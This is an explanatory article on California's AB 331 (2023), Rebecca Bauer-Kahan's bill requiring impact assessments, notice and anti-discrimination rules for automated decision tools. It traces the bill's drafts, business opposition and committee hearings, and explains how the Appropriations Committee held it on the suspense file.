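# California's AB 331 (2023): Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decision tools

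## What the bill would have required

AB 331 was a 2023 bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly. It would have required companies and public agencies that build or use AI tools for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, credit and health care, to assess the tools every year. It would also have banned the use of tools that result in discrimination. Two Assembly committees passed the bill in April 2023, but the Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state, held it on May 18. The bill formally died on January 31, 2024, according to *AB 331* (2023), a record of the bill by the news organization CalMatters.

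The bill called such a system an *automated decision tool*. The tool typically takes in data about a person and returns a score, ranking or verdict, which either decides the matter or goes to an official or manager who decides. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), illustrated the danger with a case from Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used privately built software, with minimal oversight from its employees, to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Relying on the software's output, it wrongly accused 40,000 people. Many had to pay heavy fines or declare bankruptcy, or lost their homes to foreclosure. Fewer than 8% of the charges held up on appeal. The committee took these figures from a 2020 article in *Time*. The Senate Judiciary Committee had cited the same case in *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) and put the cost to Michigan at $47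 million, with millions more in lawsuits.

Bauer-Kahan's office gave an example of bias in *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate Automated Decision Tools*, citing a *Science* study of an algorithm that hospitals used to guide patient care. The algorithm used spending on a patient's health care to measure the patient's needs. The California-Hawaii NAACP explained in its letter of support that Black patients face more poverty and spend less on care. As a result, the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients, and they missed out on care they needed.

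AB 331 would have outlawed discrimination by automated decision tools, but a tool that was equally inaccurate for everyone would have stayed legal under the bill. People affected by such a tool's errors would have had to rely on the bill's assessment and notice requirements.

### The Blueprint, AB 13 and the early drafts

At the bill's first hearing, on April 11, Bauer-Kahan described it as "modeled after President Biden's AI Bill of Rights", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2023). The model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper of policy proposals that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on October 4, 2022. It sets out five principles, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection matched four of them to parts of the bill:

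- Safe and effective systems: the yearly impact assessments.
- Protection against algorithmic discrimination: a program for managing the risk, an employee in charge of it, and the ban itself.
- Notice and explanation: the duty to notify people that a tool is in use.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: a limited right to ask for a different process.

The bill left out the fifth principle, data privacy, on which California already had extensive laws. The Blueprint also went further on the principles the bill did adopt. For example, it called for consulting the public while a system is still being designed, which AB 331 did not require.

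California legislators had tried to regulate these systems before. In 2021 Ed Chau, who then chaired the same privacy committee, introduced AB 13, the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act. CDIA (2021), a trade association for the consumer data industry, noted that the bill was identical to one Chau had carried the year before. According to his office's *AB 13 Fact Sheet* (2021), it would have required any California business that provides a person with a program or device using an automated decision system to test it continually for bias and assess its discriminatory impacts.

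By April 2021, amendments had narrowed AB 13 to state agencies' purchases and required an assessment only from companies bidding for high-risk contracts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021). The Assembly passed the bill on June 1, as its sponsor, the Greenlining Institute, announced in *California State Assembly Advances Groundbreaking Legislation to Limit Algorithmic Bias* (2021). By July, the Senate Judiciary Committee described a bill under which agencies would only encourage bidders to submit an assessment, not require it. Opponents still objected that a bidder without one would be at a disadvantage. The bill stalled in the Senate that year, and CalChamber (2021), the state's chamber of commerce, credited its own coalition. Legislators later replaced the bill's contents with an unrelated measure, according to Capitol Weekly's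 *AB 331*.

The privacy committee's analysis of AB 331 lists AB 13 as related legislation but does not call it a model. The resemblance is still clear. AB 331 applied the impact assessment to private business, as Chau had at first, but would have made it compulsory.

The bill's first text, dated January 30, 2023, was a placeholder that imposed no duties. It only declared the Legislature's intent to enact an "Artificial Intelligence Act" in line with four principles, which the committee later traced to the Blueprint. The version of March 16, in the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), replaced the declaration with a full new chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code. This version contained most of the later bill but bound only private parties, so it would have imposed duties on the company behind software like Michigan's but not on the state agency running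 it. The required analysis of adverse impacts covered only sex, race and ethnicity, and the maximum fine for failing to file an assessment was a flat $10,000.

Two weeks later, on March 30, Bauer-Kahan widened the bill. The new version, which CalMatters reproduces, covered state and local agencies as both builders and users of tools. It extended the analysis of adverse impacts to color, religion, age, national origin, limited English proficiency, disability, veteran status and genetic information, and it added reproductive health to the definition of discrimination. It defined artificial intelligence, which the March 16 text had left undefined, and specified what a notice had to contain. It also made each day of use without a filed assessment a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000 per day.

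Amendments in April, mostly about who could sue and on what terms, produced the final text of April 19. AGORA's archive of AI legislation has a clean copy, *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023). The official page strikes through deleted words, but a printout such as the California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023) loses those marks, so a ban on city and county rules, which Bauer-Kahan had dropped, still appears to be in the bill.

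### Which tools, which decisions

The final text defined an automated decision tool as a system that uses artificial intelligence and was specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or be a controlling factor in them. It defined artificial intelligence broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives, which probably includes much ordinary statistical scoring.

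The second condition narrowed the definition more than the first. A general-purpose chatbot that a manager used to rank résumés would seem to fall outside it, since nobody had marketed or modified the chatbot for that job. The wording is less clear about a tool that a company builds from scratch for itself and never markets. The definition of a developer refers to tools for a company's "own use", which suggests that the drafters meant to cover them, but the definition of the tool requires marketing or modification.

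A *consequential decision* was one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in any of eleven areas: employment, education, housing, essential utilities, family planning, health care, financial services, criminal justice, legal services, voting, and access to benefits or services or the assignment of penalties. The last area is nearly a catch-all. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the decisions made by software that replaces an elevator operator would not be consequential. A system that schedules fast-food workers' shifts would likely qualify, because the employment category included automated task allocation. So would a tool for predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend, if it were adapted to decide who gets help on leaving prison.

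The bill never defined *controlling factor*, although the phrase was important to its scope because few organizations let software make such decisions entirely alone. The committee's staff defended the omission as a source of flexibility and suggested that the tool's output must ultimately determine the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different result. In their example, a system that produces credit scores is an automated decision tool if the score could outweigh every other factor in a home loan decision. The example does not quite match the test, because even a minor factor can change the result in a close case, while a dominant factor may make no difference in a lopsided one. The staff's test also looks at how a tool affected a particular decision, whereas the bill's definition depends on what the tool was built for. A business unsure whether the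 bill applied to it would have had only the staff's reading to go on, and that reading was not part of the bill.

The bill defined a *deployer* as a person, company or agency that uses an automated decision tool to make a consequential decision. A *developer* was one that designs, codes or produces such a tool, or substantially modifies an AI system for use in making such decisions. The same organization could be both deployer and developer.

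The bill defined *algorithmic discrimination* as unjustified differential treatment or impacts that a tool contributed to and that disfavored people because of their race, sex, age, disability or any other classification that state law protects. This covered effects as well as intentions, and apparently applied even if the tool was only a partial cause. The definition did not explain "unjustified," so it gave no rule for telling a lawful disparity from an unlawful one.

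### Assessing the tool

AB 331's main requirement was an *impact assessment*, a written evaluation that deployers and developers would each have had to complete by January 1, 2025, and every year after that. The required contents for the two groups overlapped.

| Contents | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended benefits, uses and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs, and their part in the decision | Yes | Yes |
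| Types of data about people that the tool collects and processes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential adverse impacts of the deployer's use, by protected characteristic | Yes | Yes |
| Response to the risk of discrimination | Safeguards now in place or planned | Measures taken so far |
| Role of people in using or monitoring the tool | How they will do it | How they can do it |
| Whether actual use matches the developer's statement of intended uses | Yes | No |
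| How anyone has tested or will test the tool for validity or relevance | Yes | No |

The bill divided duties between developers and deployers according to what each could be expected to know, with one exception. A developer would have had to analyze the adverse impacts of "the deployer's use", even though a vendor with hundreds of customers may know little about how each one sets its cutoffs or whom it screens.

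Both lists called for descriptions and analysis, but neither prescribed a statistical method, set a maximum level of disparity, or required an outside auditor. Bauer-Kahan's office had promised in its announcement that assessments would cover the rigor of the statistical analysis. The closest requirement in the text was that deployers describe how the tool "has been or will be evaluated", which a deployer could satisfy with a plan. The required analysis also covered fewer characteristics than the ban did. It left out marital status, for instance, which the ban included and state civil rights law protects.

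The bill would have required a new assessment as soon as feasible after a *significant update*, rather than at the next yearly date. The term covered any new version or other change that altered a tool's use case, key functionality or expected outcomes, but not routine maintenance.

Because deployers depended on developers for much of this information, the bill would have required developers to give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and foreseeable risks of discrimination, the type of data used to program or train it, and how the developer had evaluated its validity and explainability before sale. Trade secrets were exempt. The assessment that a developer filed with the state did not have to include its evaluation of the tool.

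### Telling people, and managing the risk

A deployer would have had to notify the person concerned before or when it used a tool to make a consequential decision, or as a controlling factor in one. The notice would have had to give the tool's purpose, the deployer's contact details, and a plain-language description of the tool, including any human part in the process and how the automated part informs the decision. The duty would have applied even when a human shared in the decision. The staff analyses for the Judiciary and Appropriations committees, both in CalMatters, wrongly describe notice as required only when the decision rests on the tool alone.

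AB 331 would have let a person request an alternative selection process or accommodation if a decision about them was based solely on a tool's output. The deployer would have had to provide one if technically feasible, but could first ask for information to identify the person and the decision, and could refuse the request if the person did not supply it. The privacy committee's staff took "solely" to mean that no human discretion was involved. On that reading, the right would not apply if an employee had real power to overrule the tool. The text does not settle whether it would apply if the employee had that power but never used it.

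The bill did not require the notice to mention this right. It also did not require deployers to explain an adverse result or hear an appeal, though the Blueprint's principle includes access to a person who can "quickly consider and remedy problems".

AB 331 would have required deployers and developers to maintain a governance program of administrative and technical safeguards against reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The safeguards could vary with the organization's size and resources and with the cost of the available methods. At least one employee had to oversee the program, with authority to tell the employer in good faith that a tool broke the law. The employer then had to look into the matter promptly and completely. The bill added no protection of its own against retaliation. The program also had to include a yearly review of policies and procedures, and the organization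 had to keep its assessments for two years.

A developer's program was supposed to ensure compliance with the developer's own duties. But an April amendment, meant as a correction, mistakenly changed the program's cross-reference from the section containing the developer's assessment to the section on notice, which applies only to deployers.

Deployers and developers would also have had to publish an easily accessible policy statement summarizing the types of tools they used or supplied and how they managed the risks of discrimination.

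The bill would have required assessments to be filed within 60 days of completion with the Civil Rights Department, which enforces California's civil rights laws. The department could have shared them with other state bodies. Its estimate of the cost of this work counted against the bill in May. Failure to file would have carried an administrative fine of up to $10,000 per violation, and each day someone used a tool without a filed assessment would have been a new violation. Discrimination itself would have been handled through lawsuits, not this fine.

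### A landlord with 12 employees

Suppose a landlord with 12 employees buys a screening service that its vendor markets to landlords. The service uses AI to turn each applicant's credit, eviction and income records into a score, and the landlord rejects anyone who scores below a cutoff. In 2024 the service affects 1,500 applicants. Housing is one of the eleven areas the bill covered, so the landlord would be a deployer and the vendor a developer.

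The bill would have exempted deployers with fewer than 25 employees from performing and filing the impact assessment and from the governance program, unless, as of the end of the prior calendar year, they had deployed a tool that affected more than 999 people per year. With 1,500 applicants, the landlord is well over that threshold. The threshold counts the people a tool affects rather than tenants, so a small firm with few vacancies and many applicants could cross it. With 900 applicants, the landlord would have been exempt from those duties but would still have had to notify applicants and publish its policy statement. The vendor would have had no exemption at any size. The Judiciary Committee's analysis describes the exemption as also covering small developers, but the bill's text limits it to deployers.

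The landlord must therefore have a written assessment by January 1, 2025. In it, the landlord must state that the tool's purpose is to screen rental applicants, explain the score and the cutoff, list the records used to produce the score, and compare this use with the one the vendor intended. The landlord must also consider whether the cutoff could disadvantage groups such as older or disabled applicants, describe the safeguards against that and the role of staff, and report how anyone has checked or will check that the score is valid for choosing tenants. Outside the assessment, the landlord must set up a governance program, put one of its 12 employees in charge of it, and publish the policy statement.

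The landlord would have to give each applicant the notice before or at the time of scoring. Because the cutoff alone decides who is rejected, a rejected applicant could also ask for another process, such as having an employee read the file. If an employee made the choice by weighing the score against references, the landlord would not have to offer an alternative, but would still have to give notice wherever the score was a controlling factor. The California Apartment Association objected, in a letter that CalMatters reproduces, that owners would have no objective way to judge an applicant who opted out and no capacity to run a second process. The association's letter omitted that the right applied only to decisions based solely on a tool, and only where an alternative was technically feasible.

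If the landlord finished the assessment on January 1, 2025, the Civil Rights Department would have to receive it by March 2. If the landlord had filed nothing by the end of April 1, the filing would be 30 days overdue. Using the service on each of those days would count as 30 violations, with a maximum fine of $10,000 each, or $300,000 in total. The department could seek less, and days on which the landlord screened nobody would not count. The March 16 version did not count violations by day, so it would apparently have capped the fine for the same lapse at $10,000.

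## Business opposition and the two policy committees, April 2023

AB 331 had to pass two Assembly policy committees before the Appropriations Committee could consider its cost. Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on April 11 and Judiciary on April 18, and each passed it 8–3. The first complaint of the bill's business opponents was about who could sue. At the Judiciary hearing, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that sharply narrowed that group, but most of the opponents' other objections went unanswered.

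The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Its letter of April 4 to the privacy committee had 18 signatories, including associations of bankers, grocers, retailers, food producers and technology companies. One signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), posted the full letter online as *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023). In their analysis of the bill, the committee's staff counted 19 opponents: the 18 signatories and the California Apartment Association. They listed the California Association of Realtors separately, as opposed unless Bauer-Kahan amended the bill. By the second hearing, the California Nurses Association had registered a position of "concern", which CalMatters wrongly counts as opposition in its table of positions.

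The bill had fewer supporters than opponents. Bauer-Kahan sponsored it herself, though outside groups often sponsor California bills, as the Greenlining Institute had done with AB 13. The California-Hawaii NAACP, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network, Oakland Privacy and the Santa Monica Democratic Club supported it from the first hearing. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, had joined them by the second. Neither committee's staff quoted any argument from Oakland Privacy or the Algorithmic Justice League.

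### The Chamber's objections

The coalition agreed that reducing bias in important decisions was critical. It pointed out that people are biased too, and argued that automated tools might reduce bias or even eliminate it one day. It said the tools could also speed up credit approvals and catch fraud, and warned that overregulation would put these benefits at risk.

The coalition first objected to the *private right of action*, which allows individuals, and not only public authorities, to sue over a violation. The March 30 text let any person sue a deployer or developer over any violation of the bill from 2026 on. The coalition called this unworkable while both the technology and the law were changing. It cited the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, under which lawmakers and voters had left most enforcement to a state agency and the Attorney General. Five years later, companies were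 still working toward full compliance. That law also had lower fines, of up to $2,500 per violation or $7,500 if intentional, compared with $10,000 in AB 331. The privacy committee's staff did not respond to either point. A week later, Bauer-Kahan removed most of the individual right to sue but kept the fine, which the Judiciary Committee's staff called "arguably justifiable" given the importance of the assessments.

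The coalition also asked what counted as one violation. A company might skip an assessment, or complete one but innocently overlook a possible adverse impact. If an oversight was a violation, the state might count it as one violation or as one for each person the tool had affected. Under the bill, each day a company failed to file an assessment was a separate violation, but the bill did not specify whether an incomplete assessment counted as filed. The privacy committee's staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan define a violation further, but she did not.

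A *right to cure* gives an accused business time to fix a violation and so avoid a claim. AB 331 allowed 45 days, but the coalition called the right "illusory". Fixing the violation blocked only an injunction, a court order to stop or change a practice. The business could still owe damages or the administrative fine. It also had to state in writing that no further violations would occur, which the coalition thought no company could honestly promise about such complex technology. Under Bauer-Kahan's April amendments, a business no longer had to demonstrate the cure to a court, and it could use the right even if it repeated a violation it had already cured. But the amendments worsened the problem that troubled the coalition most by requiring the business to make its promise under penalty of perjury.

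Two state agencies were already writing rules on the same subject. Proposition 24, a 2020 ballot measure, required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. The agency had just finished collecting preliminary comments and had not published a draft. The Civil Rights Council, part of the department that would have received AB 331's assessments, had published draft rules on automated systems in employment. The coalition also counted at least five bills on related topics, including AB 331, and feared conflicting requirements. Staff suggested clarifying the boundary between the bill and the agencies' rules, but no amendment did so.

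The coalition complained that the bill was too broad, because any of its eleven areas of consequential decisions could be the subject of its own law and the bill defined none of them narrowly. It suggested that a small business might be using an automated decision tool when it checks its appointment calendar to see whether it can offer someone a service or a job interview by a certain date. The calendar probably would not have counted, because nobody develops and markets an ordinary calendar specifically to make consequential decisions, and many calendars use no AI. The coalition's stronger objection was that the bill never defined "technically feasible", the condition on which a person's right to an alternative process depended. Staff addressed neither point.

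The coalition doubted that deployers understood a developer's technology well enough to assess it, or that developers knew how their customers might modify and use a tool. Staff replied that developers already had to give deployers documentation, and suggested that Bauer-Kahan consider requiring more, which she did not do. Staff did not answer the objection about developers' knowledge, and the amended bill made the developers' position slightly worse. Staff had drafted an amendment requiring developers to analyze adverse impacts from "the use" of a tool, but the amended bill says "the deployer's use". Staff answered the complaint that yearly assessments would burden small businesses by noting that the bill already exempted most deployers with fewer than 25 employees.

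The coalition's most striking example was a hospital emergency room that uses a tool to rank patients for treatment. The coalition argued that the bill would require doctors to stop to notify patients whose lives were at stake and let them opt out. It overstated the right to opt out, which applied only when a tool alone made the decision. The duty to notify was broader, though, and the bill had no exception for emergencies. Staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan address cases where advance notice was impossible, but the final text does not.

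Finally, the coalition wanted an exemption from the California Public Records Act, which lets members of the public request government documents, and limits on sharing assessments between state agencies. It warned that companies would otherwise write less candidly for fear that their assessments would become "litigation bait". Staff objected that secrecy might keep both the public and the state from responding to these tools in an informed way. They left it to Bauer-Kahan to weigh the two concerns, and she did not change the text.

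### The Privacy Committee hearing, April 11

Bauer-Kahan, a member of the privacy committee, told it that she did not want to hinder innovation, according to the CalMatters transcript. She argued that the bill could even lead to less bias than when people make the decisions.

Her witness, Taneicia Herring of the California-Hawaii NAACP, gave two examples. Amazon had tried to build a hiring algorithm from historical data, and it disproportionately rejected women. COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was in use in 47 states, Herring said, although judges could not fully understand how it weighted the facts about a person. AB 331 would have done less about COMPAS than Herring's testimony implied, because the required assessments would not have had to show how a tool weighted its inputs, and developers could have withheld trade secrets from the courts and agencies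 that used their tools.

The Israeli-American Civic Action Network wrote in its letter of support, which CalMatters reproduces, that a lending tool might consider neighborhood demographics. It said such a tool could unfairly deny loans to Jewish immigrants if antisemitic stereotypes had led to their neighborhood being rated as high-risk.

Nobody else in the room spoke for the bill. Ronak Daylami, who had signed the coalition's letter for the Chamber, and Lia Nitake of TechNet, a network of technology companies, testified against it. When the chair, Jesse Gabriel, called for other opponents, ten more people came forward.

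Bill Essayli, a Republican, asked why California needed the bill, since discrimination is illegal whether a person or an algorithm does it. Bauer-Kahan answered that to bring a claim under existing law, people have to know that someone has discriminated against them and show a serious disparate impact, whereas AB 331 would make companies look for bias beforehand. This was a good argument for impact assessments but a weaker one for a new right to sue, because a person suing under AB 331 would still have had to discover the discrimination, though the bill's notice would have told them a tool was in use. Essayli accepted Bauer-Kahan's aim but thought Amazon's algorithm was already grounds for a lawsuit. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, also objected to the new liability, because the technology was still at an early stage.

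Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat who had run a company with 40 million monthly users, supported the bill. He said that no automated decision tool would ever be perfect, and that companies should have a chance to correct a problem once someone notified them of it. Bauer-Kahan replied that the impact assessment gave them such a chance. She expected most tools to be discriminatory at first, and wanted companies to catch and fix the bias. She added that some companies already did these assessments and were helping her make the requirements feasible.

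In her closing remarks, Bauer-Kahan cited the committee's analysis for the claim that 50% of companies were using automated decision tools to make consequential decisions. The 50% in the analysis is the share of organizations surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey that reported using AI of any kind. A week later, she told the Judiciary Committee that these tools were making almost 50% of the decisions covered by the bill, a much stronger claim that neither committee's analysis supports.

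Gabriel announced an initial vote, evidently 7–2, and left the roll open for absent members. The final count was 8–3, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2023). Eight Democrats voted yes: Gabriel, Bauer-Kahan, Lowenthal, Steve Bennett, Jacqui Irwin, Ash Kalra, Diane Papan and Buffy Wicks. Republicans Patterson, Essayli and Vince Fong voted no. Bauer-Kahan's office, in *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee* (2023), presented the bill as a first-in-the-nation standard. The amendments she had accepted that day were only technical, so they resolved none of the coalition's main objections.

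### The Judiciary amendments

The Judiciary Committee's staff analyzed only how people and public authorities would enforce the bill. They set out a series of amendments, and Bauer-Kahan accepted all of them.

Bauer-Kahan first changed the ban itself. The earlier text prohibited deployers from using a tool "in a manner that contributes to" algorithmic discrimination, while the new text prohibited using a tool that "results in" it. Staff explained that under the earlier wording, it was unclear how a plaintiff would prove the manner of use or how a defendant would show that a tool had not contributed. The change may have mattered less than it seems, because the bill still defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified treatment or impacts to which a tool "contributes".

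Then she narrowed the private right of action. Staff thought it reasonable for people to sue over discrimination that had harmed them, but not over duties such as filing an assessment. Most people would have no way of knowing that a company had missed a filing, and might never deal with the company. Under the new text, individuals could sue only deployers, and only over discrimination. They had to prove that the use of the tool had resulted in discrimination that caused them actual harm. Staff wanted the harm requirement to prevent lawsuits by people who used a tool only to demonstrate its bias, such as a researcher who sends fake applications to a landlord. A real applicant could sue the landlord but not the vendor of the screening service, even if the vendor was responsible for the bias.

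The amended bill gave enforcement of its other duties to public attorneys: the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsels, city attorneys and some city prosecutors. Individuals still could not sue until January 1, 2026, but it set no such date for public attorneys.

| Who could act | Against whom | Over what | What they could seek | Right to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Department | Deployers and developers | Failure to file an assessment | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation | None |
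| Individuals | Deployers | Discrimination that caused them actual harm | Damages, a court declaration of their rights, attorney's fees | None |
| Public attorneys | Deployers and developers | Any violation of the bill | Injunction, a court declaration, attorney's fees and costs | Against injunctions only |

Staff also suggested giving the Civil Rights Department more power to enforce the bill. The department would hold the assessments, so it would know more than anyone about potential violations. Bauer-Kahan did not adopt the suggestion, so AB 331 gave the department no power of its own to act on discrimination that an assessment revealed.

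The last amendment removed the section that barred cities and counties from making their own rules on impact assessments and governance programs. Staff argued that local governments knew their local businesses and could help develop a statewide policy.

### Two identical résumés

Staff had to explain why the remaining right to sue was necessary when California already had two broad civil rights laws. The Fair Employment and Housing Act bans discrimination in jobs and housing, and the Unruh Civil Rights Act bans it in business establishments.

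Committee staff gave the example of two applicants, Juan Soto and John Smith, who email an employer nearly identical résumés. If the employer picks Smith based on the résumés alone, Soto may have a claim under the Fair Employment and Housing Act. If both instead apply through an online portal and an automated decision tool screens out Soto, AB 331 would let him sue the employer. The matching résumés would be evidence of discrimination, and the lost job would be the harm. Staff argued that without this right, deployers could avoid accountability by blaming the tool.

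The example does not show that this loophole existed. Staff cited no case of an employer escaping liability by blaming software, and they conceded that the two existing laws arguably covered the same ground. Daylami told the committee that the Fair Employment and Housing Act already applied to Soto's case. Essayli had made a similar argument about Amazon the week before.

AB 331 would probably have added more to existing law outside employment and housing. The Unruh Act's list of characteristics, as staff quoted it, omits age and veteran status, which AB 331 named. The bill also covered public agencies and areas such as voting and criminal justice, which are not the work of business establishments. For example, a veteran unfairly denied benefits by a county's tool would have had a clearer claim under AB 331 than under either of the older laws.

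Winning would still have been difficult, because a real applicant in Soto's position would not have Smith's résumé for comparison. The employer's impact assessment might have helped if Soto could have gotten it from the state through a public records request, which the Chamber's coalition wanted to rule out.

### The Judiciary Committee hearing, April 18

At the Assembly Judiciary Committee hearing, Daylami welcomed the larger role for public attorneys but said that the amendments had made some of the bill's problems worse, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2023). She argued that without the ban on local rules, a company could face different requirements in every city where it used a tool. She said the sworn promise of no further violations was impossible to make. She also objected that the bill still allowed fines without requiring proof of harm or clearly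 defining a single violation.

The California Apartment Association asked Bauer-Kahan to exclude rental housing from the bill. It wrote that credit and eviction reports were necessary business tools, that its members did not use them to discriminate illegally, and that letting prospective tenants opt out of them was "not logical." The bill might not have covered many of these reports, because a plain record of past evictions makes no prediction or recommendation, although a score that an AI system calculates from it could. The California Association of Realtors was worried about small housing providers that depend on other companies' software to process applications, and predicted that the bill would make renting slower and more expensive. At the hearing, Ron Kingston, who represented several apartment associations, said that landlords do not design the tools they use. The chair, Brian Maienschein,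 had asked the remaining opponents to give only their names and organizations, and he cut Kingston short.

Neither committee answered the housing groups. The Judiciary Committee's staff declined to consider the realtors' objection because the privacy committee was responsible for deciding which industries the bill should cover. But the privacy committee had already passed the bill, and its staff had not discussed rental housing as a separate problem.

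Herring testified in support again, and the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls also backed the bill. Blanca Pacheco, a Democrat, said she would vote for it but hoped Bauer-Kahan would keep working with the opposition. Bauer-Kahan said those talks were continuing. The committee then passed the bill 8–3. The transcript does not show how each member voted, but the committee apparently had eight Democrats and three Republicans, judging by a March vote on another bill in Open States' *Vote on AB 222* (2023), so the split probably followed party lines again.

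## How the bill stopped in the Appropriations Committee, May 2023

AB 331 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on April 20, 2023, two days after the Judiciary Committee passed it. Four weeks later, the Appropriations Committee stopped the bill without voting on it or giving a public reason, using a procedure that California's legislature applies to hundreds of bills at a time.

### The suspense file

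The appropriations committee in each house puts its more expensive bills on a list called the *suspense file* and decides them all on one day. This lets members consider the bills' combined cost (CalMatters, 2023). It also lets the chairs reject bills quickly and with little explanation. CalMatters (2025) called the procedure the Legislature's "most secretive" hearing.

Under the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill generally goes on the suspense file if its fiscal effect is $150,000 or more in any year, whichever public fund is involved. CalMatters, reporting on both houses in May 2023, put the threshold at $50,000. AB 331's estimated cost was more than 100 times the higher figure, so the bill would have qualified under either.

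Under the 2025–26 rules, authors are to present all their witnesses at a bill's first hearing and discuss only its fiscal effects. Members then move the bill to the file by majority vote, "without prejudice", meaning they have not yet judged it. When the committee later decides on the bill, it takes no testimony, and the author does not have to attend.

The Appropriations Committee held AB 331. *Four Actions by the Appropriations Committees on Suspense Measures* (Micheli, 2023) lists the other options as passing a bill, passing it with amendments, or making it a "2-year bill", which the committee may take up again the following January.

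### The cost estimate

The committee's staff prepared a fiscal analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, for the bill's first hearing there on May 17. Nearly all the cost they identified came from the requirement to file impact assessments with the Civil Rights Department. The department estimated that it would need 45 to 60 permanent employees, at $17 million to $20 million a year, to accept the assessments and set up a system for imposing and collecting fines. It warned that these figures were "somewhat speculative" because it had no reliable estimate of how many organizations would file.

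The cost also depended on what the department did with the assessments. AB 331 required organizations to submit them but did not require the department to review them. Storing the documents and pursuing organizations that failed to file would presumably take fewer people than examining every assessment for signs of discrimination. Staff did not break down the estimate, so it is unclear how much review the department assumed.

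Staff expected fines to bring in an "unknown, but likely significant" amount for the state's General Fund, but did not subtract this from the cost. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, 1,700 to 2,000 violations a year would have covered the department's expenses. Violations would have accrued daily, so six tools used every day for a year without a filed assessment could have produced that many. But fines would have been an unreliable source of money, because greater compliance would have reduced the state's collections while giving the department more assessments to process.

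The analysis also included much smaller costs for courts and jails, on the grounds that the bill "creates a new crime". Staff did not name the crime, but the bill's official summary identifies it as an expansion of perjury. It came from the Judiciary amendments, which made the right to cure depend on a sworn statement. Those amendments first appeared in the April 19 text, less than a month before the staff analysis.

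Staff based their estimate of court costs on a hypothetical five trials a year across the state, each lasting two days at about $8,000 per day, for a total of $80,000. They put jail costs in the tens of thousands of dollars a year, based on a maximum sentence of six months and an average cost of $29,000 to hold someone for a year. At those rates, five people serving the full six months would cost $72,500. Staff used figures for misdemeanors, although perjury is a felony in California. Five trials a year also seems high, because each would have required a public attorney to notify a business of a violation, the business to swear falsely that it had fixed the problem, and a prosecutor to bring charges. Even so, the court and jail costs together would have been less than 1% of the department's estimate.

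Staff left out some costs that could have been larger than those they counted. They gave no figure for what state and local agencies would spend to comply with the bill, although they noted that the state might have to reimburse local governments. They also did not estimate what the Attorney General would spend on enforcement, or what discrimination lawsuits would cost the courts. The total cost to the public might therefore have exceeded $20 million a year, even if the department had overestimated its own needs.

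### One bill among 755

The committee moved AB 331 to the suspense file on May 17 and acted on it the next day. The chair, Democrat Chris Holden, had 755 bills to cover and read the results in alphabetical order by author, according to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2023). When he reached AB 331, he gave its number, author and subject, announced that the committee was holding it, and went on to the next bill.

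For the bills that passed, Holden applied one of two standard roll calls or announced that Republicans were not voting. Holding a bill required no vote. Josh Lowenthal and Diane Papan, who had voted for AB 331 in the privacy committee, also sat on Appropriations, but the procedure left no record of whether they still supported it.

The committee held four of Bauer-Kahan's 13 bills on the file, or 31%. It advanced 534 of the 755 bills overall and stopped the other 29%, so the results do not suggest that it singled her out.

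The decision ended AB 331's chances for 2023, because bills had to pass their first house by June 2 to continue that year. The bill could still advance in 2024, since California's legislative sessions last two years. A bill introduced in the first year has until the end of January in the second to pass its first house (RCRC, 2023). The committee took no further action, and AB 331 died under this constitutional rule on January 31, 2024. The committee filed it with the Assembly's Chief Clerk the next day.

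### Why the committee held it

The record contains a cost estimate and the bill's outcome, but no statement from the committee connecting them, so any account of the committee's motive is an inference.

The budget may explain why the bill stopped. California faced a deficit of $31.5 billion, and Governor Gavin Newsom had urged legislators six days earlier not to send him a long list of expensive bills that he would have to veto. Hiring 45 to 60 permanent employees would have been a lasting expense, which is harder to justify during a deficit. After the hearing, Holden told CalMatters that the deficit was "a lens that we have to look through all the bills", but he was speaking about the whole file, most of which passed, and not about AB 331 in particular.

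The committee could have amended the bill to reduce its cost, as it did with other bills that day. For example, it removed a $50 million appropriation from a bill about rivers on the Mexican border. For AB 331, it could have let organizations keep their assessments until the Civil Rights Department asked for them, which would probably have eliminated much of the department's work. The state would have had more difficulty finding violations, but the bill's other requirements could have survived. The cost of AB 331 therefore explains its vulnerability better than it explains the committee's decision to hold the bill instead of amending it.

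Business opposition might account for the difference. Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance* (2023) reported that business groups had fought that year's AI bills intensely, arguing that they could stifle innovation. The coalition against AB 331 had lost two recorded votes in April. By holding the bill on the suspense file, legislators could give the coalition what it wanted without voting against a civil rights bill. There is no direct evidence that this was their reason.

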